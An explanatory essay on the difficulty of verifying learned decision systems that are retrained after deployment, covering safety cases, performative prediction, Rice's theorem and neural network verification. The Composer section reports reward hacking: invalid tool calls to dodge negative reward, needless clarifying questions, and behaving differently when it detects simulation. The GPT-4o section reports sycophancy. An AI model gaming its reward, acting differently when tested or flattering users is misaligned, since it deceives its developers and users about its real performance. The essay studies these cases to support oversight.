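# Verifying learned decision systems that keep updating after deployment

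## The systems in question and what verifying one would mean

A learned decision system is a computer program that chooses actions using a rule it acquired through training, not one that a person wrote. Driverless taxis, delivery robots, some insulin pumps and coding agents depend on such rules. Many of these systems keep changing after release because their developers record what happens in use and train the rule further on those records. Verifying a system means showing that it meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers can in principle do this for a program that stays the same, but if the program changes every month or every few hours, the version they verify will soon be replaced.

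### From simulator to street and back

The process usually begins in a simulator, a program that stands in for the world during training and testing. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes one that generates random layouts of paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians around the robot and its handler. The simulator pushes the robot steadily forward while a learning algorithm adjusts its forward, sideways and turning speeds. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with numerical rewards, to produce a *policy*, the learned rule that turns the system's observations into actions. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that simulation also lets a developer stage fog, snow or a crash without endangering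 anyone.

The developer then releases the policy, and its use produces a *deployment log*, a record of situations, actions and outcomes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company uses such logs to improve its driverless taxis. A second model, the Critic, flags poor behavior in the driving logs. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event and trains the driving policy on it. The Critic then checks the fixes in the simulator, and the changed policy reaches the road only once the company's safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". Any such change to the policy's parameters after release is an *update*. The cars then produce new logs, and the process repeats.

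Waymo derives the driving policy, the simulator and the Critic from one underlying model, which it presents as a strength. However, a blind spot in that model could appear in both the driver and the tools that test it. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week, and tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo still holds that nothing replaces the miles a car drives with no human in it, because they reveal situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

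### Frozen, batched and continuous

How often a policy changes, and whether anyone tests it in between, decides what sort of evidence a developer can have.

A *frozen* system keeps the parameters it had at release. Its surroundings may change, but evidence about the policy at release is still evidence about the policy in use.

Other developers update in *checked batches*, where each new version is a distinct object that must pass a check before it replaces the old one. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes putting safety-relevant software updates through the same analysis as the first release, against twelve acceptance criteria. Some developers also commit in advance to the kinds of change they will make. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor updates its coding model in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers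 billions of tokens (the small chunks of text such models process) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs evaluations to catch regressions, and releases the result. Like Waymo, Cursor checks each new version before release, but five hours leaves little time for checks that need a person.

The test can also take place in real use. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a candidate robot policy gets a fixed number of real trials, with the old policy as a fallback. If the candidate fails and the old policy rescues the task, the task is logged as a success, so the procedure scores the candidate skill by skill as well as on finished tasks. A candidate that the robot used too rarely to judge does not go into service.

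In *continuous* learning, versions become harder to tell apart. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose pooled experience improves a shared policy, which then goes back to the fleet to collect more. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does this with up to 96 robots. Training runs while the robots work, and individual robots may be running different versions at the same moment. The method has four steps (collect, encode, retrieve, fine-tune), and none of them is a release test. The success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so the approach works as a way of learning. But anyone asking whether "the fleet's policy" is safe has to specify the version, the robot and the time.

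The categories have no sharp boundaries, and updating in five-hour batches is close to updating continuously. In practice, verification depends on whether any version stays unchanged long enough to be tested, and whether a bad result would stop its use.

### A robot at the curb

Imagine a company that runs delivery robots on sidewalks. Whenever a robot reaches a road, its policy has two actions to choose from: cross or wait. Real robots face the same choice. Starship Technologies, which operates the largest such fleet, says its machines assess the traffic first, stay put if in doubt, and cross only at points mapped beforehand. The invented company is much smaller, and its figures are these:

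| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training | 10 million simulated crossings |
| Real use, whole fleet | 20,000 crossings a month |
| Updates | one a month |
| Limit on hard braking | a driver has to brake hard at most once in 1,000 crossings |
| Limit on collisions | at most one in 10 million crossings |

The two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and most of the difficulty comes from that gap. A fleet exactly at the braking limit would force about 20 drivers a month to brake hard, which is enough to see in a log. A fleet exactly at the collision limit would hit something once every 500 months on average, or almost 42 years, and the company would have replaced the policy about 500 times in that period.

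A bigger fleet helps less when the policy is updated often. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 crossings a day by over 3,000 robots, and about 200 million crossings in all. At that pace, 10 million crossings take 80 days. With monthly updates, those 80 days would cover parts of three or four versions, so the crossings would not all be evidence about the same policy.

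### The terms, applied to the robot

Formally, a policy is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Learning from Fleet Experience* writes it as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$, the probability the policy assigns to the next short run of actions $A_t$ given an observation $o_t$ and an instruction $g$. An update changes the parameters $\theta$. For the delivery robot, the instruction is always "deliver this". For example, when the robot observes a car 40 meters away approaching at 30 km/h, it waits.

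A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "At most 1 crossing in 1,000 forces a driver to brake hard" would still need a threshold for hard braking, perhaps a deceleration in meters per second squared, and a way to tell that the robot was the cause. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* about "maintain a safe distance", which has no definite meaning until someone states the context and the assumptions.

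*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether a system that meets it is fit for its purpose. A robot that never leaves the curb forces nobody to brake and hits nothing, so it satisfies both limits and passes verification. It should still fail validation because it delivers no groceries. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), draws roughly the same line for medical devices, separating meeting the design requirements from being safe and effective for the intended purpose. The draft also separates tests of the model from tests of the whole device. That distinction matters for the robot too, since its policy can respond correctly to every car the camera detects and still fail because the camera missed one.

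These terms are used loosely. IMDRF also uses "external validation" for testing a model on data kept apart from its training set, and *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* uses "verification" for its window of trials, which is strictly speaking a performance test.

Suppose an engineer asks a verification tool whether the policy waits whenever a car is less than three seconds away. A *sound* verifier never reports this as proved if the robot would cross in front of some such car. A *complete* verifier always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answers "don't know" to everything is sound. Bensalem and colleagues sort existing tools for neural networks along similar lines. Constraint solvers return a definite yes or no, while methods that use approximate bounds can handle larger networks but give only a one-sided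 guarantee. These methods may confirm that a property holds, but the engineer learns little when they fail to confirm it.

The *harm rate* is the share of decisions followed by a harm defined in advance. For the robot, each crossing counts as one decision. If the log shows 10 hard brakings in 20,000 crossings, the observed rate is 1 in 2,000. What the company wants to know is the underlying rate, and for that Bensalem and colleagues give a useful formula. They write the error of a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

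$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{N}(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over possible situations, $f(x)$ is the right answer, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the network gets it wrong, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting that situation in use. This counts mistakes, and a harm rate counts harms (a robot that misjudges an empty road hurts nobody), but the structure carries over. The weights $O_p$ belong to the place where the robot works. The same policy, with not a single parameter changed, has one harm rate in a quiet suburb and another beside a school.

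A *confidence level* says how often a method of calculating bounds gets it right. Bensalem and colleagues put such guarantees in the form

$$P(\mathrm{err} \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$$

with $\epsilon$ the bound on the error and $1-\delta$ the confidence. If the robot's crossings are independent of each other, 10 hard brakings in 20,000 give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,180 at 95% confidence, just inside the limit. Twelve would still do, and 13 would not. The 95% belongs to the method: over many uses, it produces a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty.

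A small number of trials gives only a weak upper bound on the failure rate. The 98.3% success rate on phone packaging comes from 118 successes in 120 trials. Even if all 120 had succeeded, the same kind of calculation would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 40.

### Three kinds of claim, and what would refute each

When the company tells a town council that its robot crosses roads safely, it could have any of three quite different claims in mind.

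There might be a proof that, in a mathematical model of the crossing, the current policy outputs "wait" for every combination of positions and speeds that would bring a car to the robot's path within three seconds. The proof covers infinitely many cases without exception, so a single counterexample inside the model would invalidate it, as would an error in its reasoning. A collision on a real street might not. If the camera missed the car, the theorem still holds, but the premise that the robot knows where the cars are was false. Zheng and colleagues describe the same failure with a pedestrian whom the perception software misses, where the downstream reasoning can be formally correct about a world model that is wrong. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that checking a step does not supply a legitimate specification either.

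Or the company might have a statistical bound, such as 95% confidence that the hard-braking rate is below 1 in 1,000 across a population of crossings. The population here is all the crossings the fleet will make under stated conditions. One incident does not refute this bound, and neither does a month with 25 hard brakings, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have 25 or more in about one month in six. A month with 40 would be overwhelming evidence against it. A critic can also challenge the sample without waiting for any incidents. If the logged crossings took place on summer afternoons and the fleet now works winter evenings, the bound may describe the wrong population even if the arithmetic is correct.

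Bensalem and colleagues concede that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, which rules out failures altogether. They accept it because they consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in an open environment, and they prefer measuring safety in probabilities to looking for a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. Zheng and colleagues give proof a larger role, but only for components and interfaces small enough to specify and check. Neither group expects a proof that covers a whole robot on a real street.

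The company's own log can't show that the system meets the collision limit, so the company would need a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument might start from two premises: hard brakings happen at most once in 1,000 crossings, and at most one hard braking in 10,000 ends in a collision. Together they imply at most one collision in 10 million crossings, which is the limit. The log supports the first premise, but the second needs other evidence, because at 20 hard brakings a month the company would wait 500 months to see 10,000 of them.

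The argument also has a flaw that can be found without any logs. A driver who never sees the robot does not brake, so some collisions will happen without hard braking first, and the multiplication leaves them out. An objection like this defeats a safety case before anyone has been hit, and the company then has to repair the argument or withdraw it. New evidence can also defeat a safety case. Zheng and colleagues want assurance cases to stay open after release, so that evidence from use can strengthen or overturn a claim. They warn against merging proofs, statistics and field observations into a single confidence score.

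The monthly update affects each claim differently. A proof about June's policy does not cover July's unless someone has shown that the update preserves the property. June's log records what June's policy did, and using it to predict what July's will do requires further assumptions. Part of a safety case can remain valid after an update. Zheng and colleagues expect that an update may need only local re-checking if it leaves a component's agreed inputs and outputs intact, while a change at the boundary between components can invalidate several claims at once.

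## Why correctness is so hard to prove

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had the language model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks. A delivery robot's policy is still hard to prove correct, mostly because people cannot fully say what a good decision is, a proof covers only a model of the world, logs leave out much of what happened, and the policy keeps changing.

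### Nobody can fully specify a good decision

Claude's proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The requirement came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the expected outcome of each test as a mathematical property, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. Not crashing is a sensible requirement for almost any program, whatever it is for, so meeting it doesn't show that a program does its job. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would pass, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs.

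Specifications get harder to write once they describe the program's job. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions that the programmer states. On a benchmark of 164 small programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the model's attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no condition on the result at all, so the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the specification. (That last figure undercounts the useful conditions, because a programmer can write a sensible one without referring to a separate specification.)

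A condition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires a result of zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the function returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. A second system required every proof to refer to the specification, but 11.48% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.82% on another still failed tests that the model had not seen.

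We can easily repair the specification for the largest number by requiring that the result be in the list and that nothing in the list exceed it, but the robot's crossing has no such repair. An engineer might start with "wait if a car is less than three seconds away" and then think of cyclists, of a driver who has stopped to let the robot go, and of a wheelchair user who needs the curb ramp where the robot is standing. The engineer can add a rule for each case, but the rules will conflict (clearing the ramp may mean rolling into the road), and they will cover only the cases the engineer thought of. Engineers train a policy partly because nobody knows how to write down the whole rule.

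Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the basic point about TLA+, a popular language for specifying software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing a model. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this claim, but the Dafny figures support it.

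An incomplete specification still allows useful proofs, such as a proof of the three-second rule. Training, however, requires a score for every outcome, including those for which nobody has a rule. Developers therefore use a *proxy reward*, a measurable signal that stands in for what they want. For the robot, it might be the number of on-time deliveries minus a penalty for each hard braking. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way this fails. The designers of a game-playing agent want it to finish the game but reward it for its score, and the agent discovers behavior that earns far more points than finishing would.

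### A proof covers a model of the world

The library proofs assume a RISC-V chip running one single-threaded program, with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. If a real chip behaved differently, the program could crash even though the proof was valid. That risk is small because manufacturers build the chips to the same published instruction set that the proofs' model of the chip follows. The risk would be larger for a proof that assumed drivers obey traffic law, because drivers break it.

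Suppose the company proves that its robot never starts to cross when a car would reach its path within three seconds, but the proof assumes that cars keep a constant speed. A car 30 meters away traveling at 30 km/h would arrive in 3.6 seconds, so the robot may go. If the driver then accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, the car arrives in 2.7 seconds, which is less than the margin the theorem seemed to guarantee. The theorem is still true because it applies only to cars that keep a constant speed.

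The company could stop assuming that cars move at constant speed, then allow for cars pulling out of driveways, then for cars without lights. Each change makes the proof cover more of what happens on a real street, but it also adds situations in which the robot has to wait. If the robot had to be safe against anything a car could physically do, it could never cross most streets.

A simulator is also a model, so passing tests in it has the same limits. Jackson and colleagues report a mismatch between Cursor's simulated coding environments and real use, even though the environment being copied is itself a computer and should be easy to simulate. They say the person using the computer is the hardest part to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the company's coding model can sometimes tell a simulated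 environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in the simulation, trying tricks that raise its reward. A faithful simulator does not help much if the policy responds to whatever small difference remains. Developers can measure some of the gap between simulated and real performance, but those measurements are harder to trust when the policy reacts to the test itself.

### What a deployment log leaves out

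Logs from real use avoid this trouble, since the cars and drivers in them are real. They are incomplete in other ways.

A log records only the result of the action the policy took. When the robot waits, nobody finds out whether crossing would have been safe. Suppose July's update makes the policy cross in 500 situations a month where June's policy would have waited. June's 20,000 logged crossings include none in those situations, which are the ones the company most needs to know about. In a simulator, a developer can replay one situation as often as needed. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Cursor's model, told Sequoia Capital that simulated training might make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a real user's request yields one.

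Results can also come too late. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of its model suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that wait to grow to several hours as the model takes on longer tasks, though they also expect the feedback to be clearer because users will be judging finished work. But a bug in accepted code might not surface for a month. By then, a company releasing every five hours could have shipped 144 newer versions, and it may have logged the edit as a success.

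People hide a system's failures when they correct them. A driver brakes for a robot that misjudged the gap, or an employee steers a stuck robot off the road by remote control, and the log shows a completed delivery. The same problem occurred in the robot trials where a fallback policy rescued the task and the log counted a success. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes doctors who intervene whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If the treatment works, the patient stays well and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn that such patients are at low risk.

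### When the policy changes its own data

The doctors' case belongs to a field called *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, though economists had worked on the same problem in the 1950s. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives two examples with opposite effects. A website's recommendations tend to come true because people click on what it ranks highly, while a traffic app's forecast of a clear road comes out false because drivers crowd onto the route it recommends.

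Standard machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a logged case and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for predicting it badly. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data produces the same model.

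Suppose the robot's policy estimates the share $p$ of drivers who will slow down for it, and moves off sooner when $p$ is high. Suppose also that 30% of drivers would slow down anyway, and that a further share, equal to half of $p$, slow down only because the robot is already rolling toward them. The true share is then $0.3 + 0.5p$. If the policy starts with an estimate of 30%, retraining raises it to 45%, then to 52.5%, and it settles at 60%. The estimate is then exactly right and matches every month's log, but the model's stability is not a sign of safety, because half of the drivers who slow down do so only because the robot forced them to.

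Hardt analyzes equations of this form, in which an outcome depends partly on a *stable signal* that the model does not influence (the 30%) and partly on the model's own prediction, with a feedback strength $\beta$ (0.5 for the robot). Plain retraining settles when $\beta$ is between −1 and 1. Adding a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions widens that range to between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty lets retraining settle even when feedback is very strong. However, the penalty also biases the prediction. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot's estimate would settle at 30% while 45% of drivers were slowing down.

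Hardt also shows how to recover the feedback strength from two consecutive updates. For the robot, dividing the second change in the estimate (7.5 points) by the first (15 points) gives 0.5. The company could use this to find out how many drivers its robots were forcing to slow down, but only if nothing else on the streets had changed in those months.

Real policies rarely follow such a simple equation. Farina and Perdomo review more general results, which guarantee that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model makes only a small change in the data. They call these restrictions on the model's influence "patently false in practice", because people and machines often act on thresholds. The robot either crosses or waits, and at a particular gap in traffic, a tiny change in its parameters can switch it from one to the other. Drivers will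 then react to quite different behavior. Without the restrictions, a stable model may not exist.

Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the developer switch at random among several models. A stable mixture always exists, and when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is the lowest point), the number of releases their method needs to find one grows roughly as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for $d$ parameters and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 1% would need nearly 50 releases, or about four years of monthly updates. A neural network has vastly more parameters, and its loss is not convex.

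A reassuring log from one place also doesn't show what will happen in another. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, separate a model's effect on the people in its data from its effect on everyone it might later encounter. In their worst case, the people in the data behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite. For instance, drivers along the robot's existing routes might learn to slow down when it edges forward, while drivers in the next town speed up to get past it first.

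### Each update changes what has to be proved

A programmer who patches ordinary software can often show which functions the patch affects and re-check only those. A learned policy seldom allows this, because the same parameters contribute to many decisions. In each cycle, Cursor calculates new values for all of its model's weights. Many hardly change, and Dzhulgakov says the changes from one training step can fit in a file about 20 times smaller than the full model. But a small change to the weights can still make a large difference to the output. He describes a common design, also used in Cursor's model, that sends each token through 8 of 384 internal sub-networks. A difference in the fifth decimal place can change which eight it uses.

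Such a difference can arise even without an update, because computers round numbers and the rounded total depends on the order of addition. So, strictly speaking, a proof about such a network has to cover the machine's arithmetic as well as the weights.

An update can also erase behavior that used to be safe, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose the company retrains its policy on July's logs so that the robot crosses quiet streets sooner. Retraining adjusts parameters that also determine what the robot does beside a school in fog. July's logs contain no fog, so retraining on them doesn't penalize the policy for getting worse there. Developers can protect old behavior during an update, but they have to know which behavior to protect. Likewise, a fog test catches the loss only if someone thought to write it and still runs it.

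### Composer and its two exploits

Cursor's coding model, Composer, presents several of these difficulties at once. Cursor updates the model on a five-hour cycle, using rewards derived from users' reactions. These reactions include whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, according to Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026.

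Cursor works at this speed so that it can train each version almost entirely on data which that version produced. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The evaluations before release include CursorBench, which consists of real tasks from the company's own engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines of code, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

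Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the updated model and others the earlier one. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on things users plausibly care about. However, the first two measures are close to the signals that Daily Dose of DS lists as rewards, so they might well improve even if the model had learned to raise its reward without helping users.

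Composer did find ways to raise the reward. It often needs to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training probably made real attempts at hard tasks less likely because they usually received a negative reward, while invalid calls went unpenalized and so became a larger share of the model's behavior. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the team noticed the problem.

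The other exploit was harder to tell apart from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not lower its score, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not simply penalize them. But the reward never began to favor editing again, no matter how many questions Composer asked. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

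The delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. If the company's reward penalizes hard braking but not waiting, each update will make the robot a little less likely to leave the curb.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

OpenAI's case involved far more people and a slower update schedule. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The company trains such updates with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data were.

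The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Each of the changes had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is close to catastrophic forgetting in a deployed product, although OpenAI attributes it to a shift in the balance of rewards and did not show that the model had lost a skill. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasizes that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

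The update went through several checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had a specification of sorts, since its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy.

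OpenAI launched the model because of good test results, despite a few experts' unease. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the staff saw that the model's behavior was a problem, and late that night they changed the instructions that accompany every conversation as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

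### Does real use reveal the errors?

Jackson and colleagues respond to worries about training on real outcomes by comparing it with training in a simulator. A model that exploits a simulator just gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulator exposes the problem. Real users will object because they have work to finish. Each exploit then becomes in effect "a bug report", which developers can use to improve the training system. The argument is strong because if a simulator's model of users is wrong, more training in that simulator will never correct it, but a month of real use might.

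Composer's history only partly supports this. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring its model. But the reward it had built from users' reactions was encouraging those questions, so the team had to look at something else to notice them. Simulated training can also reveal exploits if someone is watching. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes simulated runs in which the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using every tool except the terminal. The team monitored training for such habits and added rewards when it needed to correct them. Much of the credit that Jackson and colleagues give to real users may therefore belong to the people watching the model's behavior. The broken tool calls don't help settle this, because nobody has said how they were discovered.

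GPT-4o is a harder case for the reply. Real users took part in the testing and liked the faulty behavior, and user approval was one of the signals that had helped to produce it. The experts, relying only on their own impressions, came closer to the problem than the A/B test did. The reply is right that full release exposed within days what the earlier checks had missed, but by then the whole user base had received the faulty version.

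Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Meeting that condition requires the same missing specification. Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out people who aren't users. For example, a customer who gives the robot a thumbs-up for a fast delivery doesn't know that a driver had to swerve.

Both companies were lucky that their errors, Composer's questions and GPT-4o's flattery, were frequent, easy to see in transcripts, and reversible. Collisions are rare and can't be undone. If the robot company relied on real outcomes to detect a collision rate slightly above its limit, detection would take decades, and the evidence would be people's injuries.

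### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some writers argue that nobody could verify such systems even with perfect specifications and data. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

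No checker can determine, for every control program, whether it would ever drive a robot in front of a car. Suppose one could. For any program $M$, we could write a controller that first runs $M$ to the end and then drives the robot in front of a car. If $M$ finishes, the controller is dangerous. If $M$ runs forever, the robot never moves, and the controller is safe. By checking the controller, we could therefore determine whether $M$ ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) mentions an extension of the theorem to robot programs, which rules out a general method for verifying a robot's ethical and legal behavior as it runs.

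Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. It allows a sound verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". It also allows a proof about any particular program, which writers on AI sometimes miss. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". That is true of a verifier that has to handle every possible system, but it does not follow for a particular system. For example, a one-line proof shows that a controller that outputs "wait" for every input will never cross.

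*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers can still make attacks require extensive resources, and the theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular system with restricted inputs.

Melo and colleagues draw a more useful conclusion from Rice's theorem. They stress that it applies to *arbitrary* programs, and suggest that developers build systems from parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof. They also point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls such a network in a loop might run forever, but capping the number of steps prevents this.

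A developer could in principle verify a network whose input has $L$ bits by trying all $2^L$ inputs. For a color camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, $L$ is about 7.4 million, so the computation would never finish, and practical methods have to avoid testing every input. But if a robot's policy receives only the distance and speed of the nearest car, as two 16-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tests a million per second would finish in about 72 minutes, so the developer could repeat the check after every monthly update.

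## Proving properties of one frozen version

A computer can test every input to a policy that receives two 16-bit numbers. Five such numbers have about $10^{24}$ possible combinations, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second. Verification tools for neural networks avoid this by calculating with whole sets of inputs at once. They produce a proof about one version of a network, with its weights fixed.

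### Bounds and splits

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$.

To verify such a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the delivery robot, the inputs might be every combination of distance and speed that puts a car less than three seconds away, and the condition might be that "wait" scores higher than "cross". The tool tries to prove that every input in the set meets the condition, or to find a *counterexample*, an input that breaks it.

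A very small network shows how this works. For $x$ between −1 and 1, let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

and try to prove that $y \le 1$. The property is true, because $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$. The simplest tools push intervals through the layers, keeping only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The tool has shown only that $y \le 2$. To reach 2, $x$ and $-x$ would both have to equal 1, but the intervals no longer contain the information that rules this out.

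The tool can now split the input set at $x=0$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $-x$ is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the property. In this method, called *branch and bound*, the tool calculates bounds, splits the set wherever they are too loose, and continues until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample.

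Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding these two linear bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any split. α,β-CROWN, which won a 2026 competition between verifiers, propagates linear bounds of this kind through a network on graphics processors and adjusts their slopes to tighten them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It still has to split, because the bounds at every layer of a deep network leave some slack.

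### Why an exact answer can take so long

For any input, each ReLU is either active (it passes its number on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once a tool has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether the property holds. But $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

No known method always avoids this growth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check (here, by running the network on the supposed counterexample), and that a method fast enough to solve every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none.

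Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each requiring that at least one of three statements be true, and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause about $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$c = 1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

The value of $c$ is 0 when all three are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so the total reaches $n$ only if every clause holds. A few more ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach $n$ could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

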